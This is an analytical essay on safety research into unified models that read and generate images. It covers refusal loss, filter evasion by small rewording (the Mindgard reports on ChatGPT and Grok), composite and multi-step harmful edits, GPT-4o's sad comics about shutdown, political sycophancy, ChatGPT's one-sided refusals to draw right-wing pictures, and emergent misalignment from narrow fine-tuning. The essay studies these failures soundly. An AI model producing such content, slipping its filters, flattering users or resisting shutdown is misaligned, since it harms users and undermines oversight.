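Uni-SafeBench has 2,939 requests in seven tasks. Of these, 630 ask for harmful text, 390 for a harmful picture and 229 for a harmful edit to an existing picture. The other 1,690 show the model a picture and ask about it. They form four tasks, depending on whether the harm lies in the picture, the question, both, or only the combination. In one example of the last kind, a parent uploads a photograph of senior students and asks who would make the best maths tutor, and the model recommends a tall boy in a blue suit.

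The 16 models are two language models, three that also read images, and eleven unified models. Nine of the unified models are open. The other two are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana model.

A judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B, labels every output twice. For contextual safety, it receives the output with a short summary of what the user wanted, and labels the output "safe", "unsafe" or "refused". For intrinsic safety, it receives only the output and labels it "safe" or "unsafe". An output counts as safe overall only if it passes both checks.

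Each check can catch harm that the other misses. Advice to open a panel and disconnect the red wire seems safe unless the user's photograph shows high-voltage equipment. Conversely, someone may innocently ask for a description of a medical rescue and get one so graphic that it breaks the rules by itself.

### Refusals in text

The 630 requests for text give the clearest comparison, because no model had to read or draw a picture. Five of the models share a base, the open language model Qwen2.5-7B:

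| Model | Abilities | Safe on harmful text requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Text only | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Also reads images | 98.7% |
| Show-o2 | Reads and makes images | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Reads and makes images | 66.0% |
| Bagel | Reads and makes images | 51.4% |

The image-reading version was as safe as the original, while all three unified models were less safe. Show-o2 lost only about nine points, so a large loss isn't inevitable. Using a bigger base model didn't prevent a large loss. The larger Tar model lost 32 points, while Tar-1.5B lost about nine, scoring 87.6% compared with 96.5% for its base.

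Bagel's remaining safety also varied by topic. When Peng and colleagues paired harmful questions with harmless pictures, Bagel answered all 20 questions about prejudiced opinions safely, but only four of the 60 about illegal activities.

### The first word of the answer

A model that starts its answer with "I'm sorry" will usually go on to refuse. Peng and colleagues therefore examined the probabilities that three models gave to possible first tokens on the 630 text requests:

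| Model | Probability of refusal words | Probability of the likeliest token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.942 | 0.971 | 0.097 |
| Tar-7B | 0.173 | 0.857 | 0.537 |
| Bagel | 0.00002 | 0.287 | 2.880 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

H = −Σ p · log p

If H uses the natural logarithm, the uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among e^H equally likely options, or about 1.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 18 for Bagel. In Tar-7B, one opening still tends to be much more likely than the others, but it's usually no longer a refusal. In Bagel, no opening stands out as much more likely, and refusal words have almost disappeared from the options.

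The first word doesn't fully determine whether an answer is safe, since Bagel still gave safe answers to about half of the requests. The test also used only harmful requests, so it can't show whether Bagel and Tar-7B lost refusals in particular or learned to begin all their answers differently.

The refusal labels are less reliable than the overall safety scores. The judge labelled only 27.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as refusals, although refusal words had 94% of the probability at the start of an answer. The judge probably labelled many polite refusals as merely "safe". Both labels count as safe, so such mislabelling doesn't affect the comparison between models.

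### Why the open models never refused to draw

None of the open unified models received a "refused" label for a requested picture. This is partly because the judge's instructions for pictures allowed only "safe" and "unsafe", but the models also had no way to answer in words.

*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) explains why Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token, cannot refuse in words in its standard image mode. Software begins the model's reply with a start-of-image marker, and everything after it is image codes.

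A picture from these models could therefore be safe only if it failed to show the harm. JanusFlow was safe on 16.2% of the text requests but on 76.2% of the picture requests. It also had the lowest score on a general test of image generation, so some of its pictures were probably safe only because it draws poorly. Show-o2 had the highest score on the general test and was safe on 65.9% of the picture requests.

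Training a model to refuse requests in text may not remove its ability to draw the forbidden content. Aerni and colleagues showed this with pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for such content. They first taught Janus-Pro to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase very rare online, and then trained it in text to refuse requests for feet. It refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words but only 24% of those that used the rare phrase, though the rates varied a lot between training runs. In the standard image mode, the model still drew feet.

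The model's knowledge of pictures may also be partly separate from its knowledge of words. Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to reproduce nine film posters from memory. The pictures failed about 6% of the checks on their details, while its written descriptions of the same posters failed 45%. This matters for safety because a model that can't describe what it is about to draw has little basis for refusing in words.

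The gap also exists in a commercial model. Judged in context, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image failed on 0.8% of text requests, 19.1% of image requests and 45.4% of edits. Google has since replaced that model, and Peng and colleagues didn't test its successors.

### What filters can and can't see

Companies fill much of this gap with filters. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) observe in *GuardPaint* that most safeguards check either the prompt before generation or the image afterwards. ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses both kinds of filter, and they stopped most of the sexual prompts in OpenAI's tests. A test of a commercial product measures the model and its filters together, so a high safety score doesn't show that the model itself has learned to avoid harmful output.

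The simplest filters check the prompt for forbidden words. According to *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025), they often miss prompts whose harm lies in their meaning. Other filters check only the finished picture, without the user's request. The missing request matters most for edits. An edit meant to make someone look injured, for example, may add only a faint mark. On edited images, the verdicts of Uni-SafeBench's judge matched those of human annotators 93% of the time when it was given a summary of the request, but only 80% of the time without it. The annotators also agreed with each other less when they judged edited pictures without the request.

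*UniSAFE* (2026), another test of unified models, concludes that filters for a single modality can't handle the combinations these models accept. A filter that checks the request, the original picture and the result would catch more, though it still couldn't detect consent.

Other researchers have put filters inside the generation process. In a diffusion model, a half-finished picture is mostly noise, but a program can estimate the final picture from it. If ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, the noising formula for diffusion models can be rearranged to give

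x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

*InGuard* (2026) uses an estimate of this kind, in the compressed form in which many generators work. It also grades the prompt and, if the prompt looks risky, changes the numbers that represent it inside the generator. The paper reports safety rates of 97.9% to 98.8% on five open models, measured on its own set of 10,000 prompts covering pornography, gore and some intellectual property. The method works only for a fixed list of concepts. Like other filters, it offers no protection if someone runs an open model without it.

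A filter can also repair a picture instead of blocking it. GuardPaint redraws unsafe parts during generation and keeps a change only if it makes the picture comply better without straying from the prompt or lowering the quality. In *SafeEditor* (2025), a unified model describes a finished picture, assesses it against a written policy and then edits it. The model's understanding of text therefore has some influence on the picture, but only after the picture has been generated.

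### How far to trust the judge

Across all seven tasks, the judge's labels matched those of human annotators for 94.4% of contextual labels and 93.7% of intrinsic ones. When Peng and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, relabel some of the outputs, it classified 31.2% of them as unsafe in context, compared with 23.3% for the smaller judge.

The choice of judge hardly affects the main comparison. On text requests, switching to the larger judge raised the unsafe share from 1.9% to 2.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 46.3% to 49.0% for Bagel, and lowered it from 25.7% to 21.0% for Tar-7B. But the switch roughly doubled the unsafe share of newly generated pictures, from 20.7% to 39.9% for Bagel and from 19.1% to 43.2% for Gemini.

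Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that their original figures may understate the risk, but the larger judge may instead be too strict. The smaller judge matched human judgments on 92.3% of generated pictures, while the two judges agreed on only 71% to 75%. If the samples are comparable, the larger judge must have differed from human judgments on at least one picture in six. The failure rates for pictures are therefore much less certain than those for text, and the smaller judge's figures are probably closer to human judgments.

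A model can also score high on safety without being useful. Uni-SafeBench has no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it doesn't penalise unnecessary refusals. Chameleon, a unified model from Meta, was safe on over 99% of requests but had the lowest usefulness score on a standard test of questions about pictures.

### Is unification the cause?

The Qwen results suggest that learning to generate images weakens a model's refusals, but image generation isn't the only difference between the models compared. Qwen2.5-VL had its own safety training, whereas Peng and colleagues say that current unified models generally get none after unification. Without that training, learning to read images might have appeared to weaken refusals just as much as learning to generate them.

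The models built on another base, DeepSeek, allow a fairer comparison. Chameleon has a different base but adds a unified model with safety training:

| Model | Image output | Safety training | Safe on harmful text requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base | No | No | 64.8% |
| Janus-Pro | Yes | No | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat | No | Yes | 97.8% |
| Chameleon | Unavailable in the test | Yes | 99.8% |

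Although only Janus-Pro generates images, its score differs from DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base's by just 1.3 points, or about eight requests out of 630. Peng and colleagues compare Janus-Pro with DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat and cite the 34-point gap as a sign that unification makes models less safe. Most of that gap probably comes from a difference in safety training. However, the comparison with the base model can't show whether adding image generation removes refusals that a model already has, because the base model had few to lose.

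Training data may explain much of the loss in Bagel. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on trillions of tokens of mixed text, image, video and web data. That much new data could overwrite a few learned behaviors, such as opening with an apology, even if the model never generated an image.

*Show-o2* (2025) describes two training stages designed to preserve the model's existing language ability. The first trains only the newly added parts, on 66 million pairs of images and text. The second trains nearly the whole model, but on a smaller, selected set of 9 million examples for understanding and 16 million for generation. This may be why Show-o2 kept most of its refusals, although the training was not designed to preserve safety.

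Some designs rule out this kind of forgetting. *Re-Align* (2026) mentions unified systems that freeze the language model and train a separate image generator alongside it. Because the language model's weights don't change, it refuses the same typed requests as before, though the system can still produce harmful pictures.

To isolate the effect of image generation, researchers would have to train two copies of one safety-trained model on equal amounts of new data and include image generation in only one. They could then give both copies the same safety training and see whether the refusals returned. Uni-SafeBench compares finished models, so it can't separate these causes. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that "unification-induced safety degradation" describes the whole process rather than one factor. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that open unified models built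 with current methods often lose refusals, and that developers rarely restore those refusals through training.

### Teaching a model to decline a picture

A model that plans a picture in words before drawing it may apply what it learned about safety in text. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) reports that this planning consistently lowered the failure rate of unified models, partly because the plans described more neutral scenes, but that the protection was fragile.

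The clearest evidence that a unified model can learn to decline comes from impossible requests. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, collected 1,050 pairs of similar image edits, one possible and one not. For example, a model can draw the path through a maze, but not through the same maze when a wall blocks the only route.

None of the eight existing models tested declined more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. Any refusal in words counted as declining, even if a picture followed, because some models' software always produces a picture. The best editor, a version of Bagel called UniREdit-BAGEL, completed 68.4% of the possible edits and declined 0.4% of the impossible ones.

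Telling the models that they could refuse wasn't enough. When told this, the original Bagel declined 55.0% of the impossible requests, but also 28.9% of the possible ones. Splitting the work between an image-reading model and a separate image editor didn't solve the problem either. The largest image-reading model tested flagged 38.6% of the impossible requests, but the editor still produced an image.

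Shi and colleagues then trained UniREdit-BAGEL on 38,224 similar pairs. The model learned to reason in words first, then either draw the picture or explain the problem and write a marker that ends the response. In simplified form, the training minimises

loss = text loss + F · image loss

where F is 1 for a possible request and 0 for an impossible one. The model therefore learns from the words in both cases, but from a target picture only when there is something valid to draw.

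After this training, the model declined 93.0% of the impossible requests and only 0.8% of the possible ones. It also completed 74.3% of the possible edits, more than before. A control model trained only on possible edits completed 72.0% of them but declined just 0.3% of the impossible requests. When Shi and colleagues replaced the explanations in the training data with generic refusals, the model declined 80.1% of the impossible requests and completed only 66.3% of the possible edits.

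These results show that a unified model can learn to decline an impossible edit before it generates a picture, without a separate filter and without getting worse at editing. They did not test whether the same training would prevent harmful pictures, because the test used the same seven kinds of task as the training and none involved harmful requests. A model can recognise an impossible edit because the instruction contradicts the picture. A request for a fake nude contains no such contradiction, so the model would have to learn to decline something it is able to do.

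## What have these models produced that nobody asked for?

Misalignment in the strict sense starts with a harmless request, whereas most of the tests described so far began with a harmful one. GPT-4o, for example, began to speak in a user's voice, and Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers. Such cases are harder to study than misuse because researchers can't write a list of forbidden requests and count how many succeed. They have to give a model a task that leaves some details unspecified and see what it adds.

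### Violent pictures from an innocent-looking instruction

In June 2026 the BBC reported that ChatGPT had produced violent and sexualised images from an instruction that didn't ask for them. Mindgard, a British AI security company, had slightly altered an instruction that people were sharing online for its funny results. According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), the altered version didn't specify any subject, and the disturbing ones came from the GPT-5.4 model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images* describes images of a man with a severe head injury, a young woman covered in blood, and a frightened woman tied up and gagged in a dirty room. ChatGPT titled the picture of the bloodied woman "Grim crime scene aftermath".

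Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and received an automated reply. It believes OpenAI then tried to block the instruction, but minor changes got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and that it uses automated systems and human review to find harmful material. Mindgard found that further small changes still worked.

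The pictures broke OpenAI's rule against extreme gore, and the instruction didn't ask for any. But Mindgard's researchers look for weaknesses professionally, and searching for wording that produces gore is close to misuse, even if the wording looks innocent. The clearest case of misalignment would be one in which a user tried the popular version for fun and got a picture of a bloodied woman. Neither account reports such a case or gives a failure rate. The episode shows that ChatGPT could produce violent images when the request left the subject open, but not how often this happened to ordinary users.

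The filters also failed. A picture of a gagged woman in a dirty room is disturbing even without context, unlike the bikini picture in the farewell-card example, so a check on the finished picture alone could have caught it.

Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who discovered the problem, thinks the pictures reflect the data that OpenAI used to train the model. That data may explain why the model can draw such scenes, but it presumably contains many more pictures of pets and holidays. It also doesn't explain why a small change of wording made violence so much more likely.

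In July Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the technique also worked on Grok, which produced nude women and bloody body parts, though in a more stylised form. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the instruction itself. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. If each attempt has a probability p of producing a forbidden picture, the probability of at least one in n attempts is

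1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 5% chance of producing a forbidden picture, an invented figure, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. A person who keeps trying after several refusals usually wants the result, so success on the twentieth attempt is better evidence of misuse than of misalignment. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios. Its terms of service warn of sexual or violent output if users enter "suggestive or coarse language", which does not obviously describe this instruction.

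All these reports predate OpenAI's Images 2.6.

### GPT-4o on being shut down

A model may also express different attitudes in pictures and in text. In *Show, not tell*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, Tan and eggsyntax (2025) asked GPT-4o how it would react to being shut down, and had it answer in ordinary text, in an image of typed text or in a comic. The last column of the table gives a plausible range for the true rate, if the 12 answers are a random sample of what GPT-4o would say.

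| Form of the answer | Answers expressing sadness | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 of 12 | 2% to 48% |
| Image of typed text | 9 of 12 | 43% to 95% |
| Comic | 11 of 12 | 62% to nearly 100% |

Twelve answers per format are enough to suggest a real difference between text and pictures. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to express sadness in text and in images of text, a gap as large as 2 versus 9 would appear in only about one in 80 experiments. The gap between the two kinds of picture could easily be chance, since a gap at least that large would appear more than half the time even if there were no real difference.

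But these calculations only cover repeated answers to the same question, so they don't show how GPT-4o would respond to other questions or how other models would respond to this one. A hundred more answers about being shut down would narrow the ranges without making the result more general. For that, researchers would need to ask many different questions, including some that have nothing to do with the model itself.

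A sad comic from GPT-4o matters because a developer that has trained a model to discuss its own replacement calmly would presumably want it to do so in every format. The comic isn't evidence that GPT-4o feels sad, any more than a sad short story would be.

Tan and eggsyntax suggest three explanations. OpenAI may have given the model less safety training on pictures than on text, which is plausible because most open unified models get no safety training after their developers add image generation. The model may be playing a role, since the threatened robot is a familiar character from many films and a request for a picture may seem like a request for fiction. Or the words that appear in pictures in the training data, such as those on posters and protest signs, may tend to be more emotional than ordinary prose.

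A commenter on the post offered the simpler explanation that comics and handwritten notes invite drama. A comic usually needs a twist or a punchline, and an AI that calmly accepts its replacement provides neither. The commenter supported this with informal tests. The explanation is convincing for the comics but less so for the images of typed text, which need no plot and still expressed sadness nine times out of 12.

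Asking GPT-4o to write the script of a comic in ordinary text would help distinguish between the explanations. If the scripts were as sad as the drawn comics, the cause would probably be the comic form or the role that goes with it. If they were calm, a lack of safety training on pictures would be a more likely cause. The influence of training data is harder to isolate, because it may affect both the content of a comic and how the model draws it. Ideally, researchers would compare the model before and after its safety training, which outsiders can't do with GPT-4o.

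### Stereotypes in photographs and comics

The closest larger test of whether comics bring out something that other pictures don't is about stereotypes. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) gave image generators short descriptions of two people without saying which one had a certain trait or did a certain thing. In one example, either a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help with an event. A picture counts as biased if it gives the trait or action to the person the stereotype suggests, counter-biased if it gives it to the other person, and neutral if it doesn't show which person it was.

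Park and colleagues used 70 prompts in English and 70 in Korean, and asked for each scene as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The main results come from four commercial models: GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. On average, 25.9% of the photographs were biased. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. One person labelled each picture, but agreement was almost perfect on the 390 pictures they used to check the labels.

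It would be easy to conclude that comics make these models more prejudiced. But the share of neutral pictures also fell sharply, from about 62% of photographs to 18% of comics, if one averages the published results for the four models. The rest must be counter-biased:

| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased share of pictures that took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 26% | 12% | 62% | 69% |
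| Comic | 44% | 38% | 18% | 54% |

The main effect of the comic format was that the models more often assigned the role to one of the two people. A photograph can show two people standing next to each other, but a story about a failure usually has to show who failed. When a photograph did assign the role, it followed the stereotype about seven times out of ten, whereas a comic did so only slightly more than half the time. Counter-biased pictures therefore increased even more than biased ones.

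This supports the commenter's reply to Tan and eggsyntax, since requiring a story made the models commit themselves much more often. It doesn't explain the images of typed text, which Park and colleagues didn't test.

The labels also miss some of the prejudice. The pictures showed the truck driver as confused or incompetent when he failed to help, but excused the optometrist's failure with a heavy workload. In another comic, the narration said that an applicant was rejected "not only because of his facial tattoos", which seems meant to avoid a stereotype but partly repeats it. Photographs used subtler signs, such as purple hair for a person with a mental illness.

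Korean prompts led to biased pictures 7.2 percentage points more often than English ones, so a developer that tests only in English would underestimate the problem. Two open models, FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL, produced neutral pictures 93.6% of the time, but Park and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor ability to follow the prompts.

### Political leanings in text and pictures

A political slant that nobody requested is subtler than gore, and it is harder to decide what would count as having none. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) looked for political slant in ChatGPT's text and pictures, using GPT-4, with DALL·E 3 as a separate image generator.

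Their first test was a questionnaire from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They told GPT-4 to answer as an average American 200 times, and compared its average answers on 19 items with those of real people. The comparison fits a line to the answers:

answer of the average American = a + b · answer of left-wing Americans

The slope b was 0.45 for real average Americans and 0.75 for GPT-4's version of them, so GPT-4 portrayed the average American as closer to the left than they really are. With only 19 items, both slopes are uncertain. The test also measures GPT-4's knowledge of the public, which is different from how it answers when nobody asks it to play a part.

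In the next test, which was closer to normal use, Motoki and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 short essays on each of the 19 themes from each of three perspectives: general, left-wing and right-wing. A language model trained to compare meanings then scored how similar the general essays were to each side's. They were closer to the left-wing essays on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, with two ties. The largest leftward gaps were on the size of government and offensive speech. The general essays on American military supremacy were closer to the right-wing ones.

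ChatGPT drew a picture for each theme from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, then scored how similar the general picture was to each of the other two, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 did the same for the written prompts that ChatGPT had passed to DALL·E 3. On the size of government, the general picture scored 75% for similarity to the left-wing one and 30% for similarity to the right-wing one. On military supremacy, the scores were 20% and 85%. Across all the themes, the general pictures scored on average 24 points higher for similarity to the left-wing pictures than to the right-wing ones. For the prompts, the gap was 26 or 27 points, depending on which model scored them.

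Motoki and colleagues conclude that the pictures leaned left more strongly than the text. The direction of the lean is well supported, but the comparison is doubtful because they measured pictures and text on different scales. A chatbot that gives percentages may spread its scores much more widely than a program that compares sentences, even if the slant is the same. They also used only one picture per perspective for each theme, compared with 20 essays.

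If the prompts GPT-4 wrote for DALL·E 3 already leaned as far left as the finished pictures, the slant came mostly from the language model. The experiment therefore shows how a text model's political slant can pass into pictures, but it can't show whether a unified model's slant differs between text and images.

Part of the gap may also come from how ChatGPT illustrated right-wing views. Its right-wing picture of government was gloomy, in black and white, and suggested an oppressive state that keeps its people poor. Most conservatives would not illustrate their views that way. If ChatGPT draws a caricature of one side's views and a flattering picture of the other's, a neutral picture will look more like the flattering one.

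Text and images differed most clearly in refusals. GPT-4 wrote right-wing essays on every theme, but ChatGPT refused to draw right-wing pictures on racial equality, racial disparities and transgender acceptance, and said the pictures could "propagate stereotypes, misinformation, or bias". It refused no left-wing pictures. When Motoki and colleagues asked for a story about a researcher who requests the same pictures, ChatGPT drew them, and the team saw nothing offensive in the results. The refusals resemble the excessive caution that Google admitted to in Gemini, but it is unknown whether OpenAI intended them.

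Motoki and colleagues collected the pictures in January and February 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. In text, newer models still lean left by default. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between −1.23 and −0.42 on a 62-item political test with a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). But their answers moved to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican, and these shifts were eight times as large as shifts to the left.

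The paper interprets this as sycophancy, meaning that a model gives the answers it predicts people want to hear. On this view, part of the default lean comes from the model inferring that the person giving it a political test is probably on the left. The lopsided shifts could also occur because a model already near the left end of a scale has little room to move further left. Which explanation is right matters for pictures, because a request for an illustration usually doesn't look like a political test. If sycophancy towards testers causes much of the lean, ordinary pictures might lean less than audited ones.

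### Harmful training in one narrow area

Models can also pick up bad behaviour from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. Earlier research found that language models fine-tuned only to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The developer may have included the harmful examples on purpose, but a user who later asks an ordinary question did nothing to provoke a vicious answer.

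Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested whether the effect also occurs in a model that reads pictures. They took Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, and trained it on photographs of faces paired with racist answers to questions about the people shown. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each of the model's original tables of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

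W_new = W + B · A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million, and a rank of 128 means training 256,000.

Gulati and Raval then asked the model 250 everyday questions about photographs and 150 general questions without pictures. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (severely misaligned). At rank 128, the average score was 70.7 on questions with pictures and 41.2 on text alone. The untrained model scored 1.4 on the picture questions.

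Gemma3-4B answered in text both times, so the result concerns what goes into a model. It isn't evidence that a model becomes more misaligned when it generates images or speech.

Even as a finding about inputs, this result has other possible explanations. All the harmful training examples included a photograph, so a question with a photograph resembles them more closely than one without. The two sets of questions also differ in content. Everyday photographs often show people, so questions about them give the model more chances to repeat the racism it has just learned than general-knowledge questions do. To isolate the effect of the picture, researchers could replace each photograph with a written description and ask the same question.

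The scores also describe the model at its worst. It answered each question three times, and only the most misaligned answer counted. Suppose every answer scores either 0 or 100, and a share q of them score 100. The average of the worst of three is then

100 · (1 − (1 − q)³)

A score of 70.7 corresponds to a q of about 34%, and 41.2 to about 16%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real scores can fall anywhere in between, but they indicate that a typical answer was probably much less bad than the headline figures would suggest. Gulati and Raval report that scores still rose with the rank when averaged over all three answers.

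The paper also claims that a training set with only 10% harmful examples raised the score on picture questions to 39.12, with a margin of 1.51. It gives the same score and margin for a model trained at rank 8 on harmful examples alone. Two experiments would rarely agree to the second decimal place, so one of the figures may be a copying error. Further training on harmless answers reduced the misalignment substantially but did not remove it.

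For image generators, the closest evidence concerns fine-tuning on harmless pictures. *SPQR* (2025) reports that many safety methods for these models lose much of their effect when a customer fine-tunes the generator on innocent material, for example to teach it an artistic style. The customer, whom the paper calls an "unintentional attacker", doesn't intend this loss of safety, but it doesn't mean the generator will draw something explicit for a user who asks for a landscape. To repeat Gulati and Raval's experiment with images, researchers would have to train a generator on one narrow kind of harmful picture and then give it ordinary prompts on unrelated subjects.

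## How can output in several forms be tested?

A model that only reads and writes text has one kind of input and one kind of output to test. A model that handles text, images, audio and video can take any mixture of the four. Each modality is either in the mixture or not, and without the empty mixture that makes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. The output can be any of the same 15, so a single turn allows

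15 × 15 = 225

pairings of input and output.

Most products offer only a few of these 225 pairings, but the number of possible sequences grows with each turn of a conversation. If all the pairings are available, two turns allow 50,625 sequences and three allow about 11.4 million. The language of the prompt also matters. In the test by Park and colleagues, Korean prompts produced more stereotyped pictures than English ones. Results for one version of a model may also not hold for the next, and OpenAI released Images 2.6 within weeks of NewsGuard's test of Images 2.5.

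Testing even one turn in one language well takes many outputs. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.05 probability (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 harmful requests in a row. A tester who sees no failure in 300 requests can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Doing this for all 225 pairings takes 67,500 outputs for a single type of harm. Any benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that researchers run on many models, can cover only a small part of this space.

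### Seven tasks with text and pictures

*UniSAFE*, published in March 2026, is a benchmark for text and images, separate from the similarly named Uni-SafeBench. The input and output in a single turn can each be text, an image or both, which gives nine possible pairings. UniSAFE includes five of them. Three of the four it omits have text and an image together as the output, as in an illustrated news article.

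The benchmark has 6,802 cases in seven tasks. The researchers began with short descriptions of forbidden content, such as "forged university diploma", and had Gemini 2.5 Pro expand each into a detailed scene. For the picture tasks, the model then wrote four ways to request the same scene. A user can describe it in words, edit one picture, combine two pictures, or generate a harmless picture and change it in three further steps.

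The text tasks use a separate set of harmful instructions. The tester types the instruction, shows it as an image of text, or asks an innocent question about an image that contains the harmful part. Two people checked every case, and a third settled disagreements.

Three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) labelled each output, and the failure rate is the average of their verdicts. The table shows the two commercial systems and OmniGen2, an open model that can do all seven tasks:

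| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from text | 26.4% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Editing a picture | 29.0% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
| Combining two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| Editing in several steps | 31.3% | 53.9% | 17.4% |
| Text from text | 6.2% | 36.4% | 44.3% |
| Text from a picture of words | 5.5% | 26.5% | 32.8% |
| Text from a picture and a question | 12.7% | 36.0% | 34.6% |

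In UniSAFE, "Gemini 2.5" refers to two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images. OpenAI and Google have since replaced their tested models, and UniSAFE gives no results for the successors.

The picture rates also reflect filters as much as models. GPT-5 usually declined text requests in words, while both commercial systems declined picture requests by blocking them or returning an error. The open models showed no working safety filter.

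UniSAFE found that all three models in the table failed less often when harmful instructions were shown as pictures of words than when the same instructions were typed. This gives little support to some security researchers' worry that harmful instructions may bypass a model's training when presented as pictures.

### Harmless parts, harmful picture

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a twelve-year-old boy holding a glass of juice and another of a bottle of beer, then asks the model to replace what the person in the first is holding with the object in the second. Neither photograph breaks a rule, and the instruction mentions neither alcohol nor a child, but the resulting image shows a child holding a beer. A filter that checks the two photographs and the instruction separately would pass all three.

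The same thing can happen over several turns. A user might ask for a family party, then for a boy at the table, then for a row of bottles, and finally for the boy to pick one up. A filter that checks only the latest request won't flag "have him pick one up".

Combining pictures raised GPT-5's failure rate from 26.4% to 34.8%. The comparison is fair because both tasks target the same 781 scenes, and with that many cases, chance would rarely produce an eight-point gap. Gemini's rate hardly changed, so combining pictures doesn't increase the danger for every model. Both models failed more often when the scene emerged over several steps than when the user described it all at once.

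### The gap between pictures and text

UniSAFE's main finding is that image tasks are consistently more vulnerable than text tasks. The table seems to support this, especially for GPT-5. But the image tasks share one set of scenes and the text tasks share a different set of 1,226 instructions, so their results aren't directly comparable. The image scenes include copyrighted characters and misuse of a person's likeness, while the text instructions include malware, scams and leaks of private data. Nothing ensures that the two sets are equally hard to refuse.

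The wording of the text requests also makes a large difference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 48.7% of UniSAFE's typed instructions but on only 1.3% of the harmful text requests in Uni-SafeBench. UniSAFE disguises its instructions as ordinary jobs, such as translating a sentence or summarising a technical process. A model that refuses a blunt request may still translate a threat. Some developers would allow that. OpenAI's rules, for example, let a model translate sensitive material that the user supplies.

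This also affects the evidence that unified models lose their refusals. In Uni-SafeBench, Bagel was far less safe than Qwen2.5-VL. On UniSAFE's disguised requests, Bagel failed 54.5% of the time, only about six points more than Qwen2.5-VL. The refusals that Bagel lost may have protected mainly against blunt requests.

The judges are another problem. The paper reports a correlation of 0.962 between their ratings and those of three human annotators, but the researchers calculated it from 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task, rather than from single outputs. Averaging removes most of the disagreement about individual cases. A correlation also stays high if the judges are consistently too lenient, as long as their ratings rise and fall with the human ones.

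The judges were in fact more lenient than people, but mainly on text. The ratings run from 0 for a refusal and 1 for a harmless output to 3 for a highly dangerous one. Averaging the published ratings over the picture tasks and over the text tasks gives:

| System | Pictures, people | Pictures, judges | Text, people | Text, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
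| Qwen | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.67 |

The judge models rated all three systems as clearly riskier when producing pictures than when producing text. In the annotators' ratings, the gap is smaller for GPT-5, small for Gemini and absent for Qwen, where Qwen-Image made the pictures and Qwen2.5-VL wrote the text. Much of the difference that UniSAFE reports may therefore come from judge models missing harm in text. GPT-5 probably is still riskier with pictures, but the size of the difference is uncertain because its failure rate on typed instructions was 2.1% when judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.3% when judged by GPT-5 nano.

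Those two figures are also evidence against the common suspicion that judge models favour models from the same company, because GPT-5 nano was the strictest judge of GPT-5's text.

For a fairer comparison, testers would request an article about a single event, such as the invented ballot fraud, and a photograph of it, then have people rate both for the harm they could do. The comparison would still be imperfect, since raters would have to decide how many misleading sentences are as bad as one misleading photograph.

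### Safe or just incapable?

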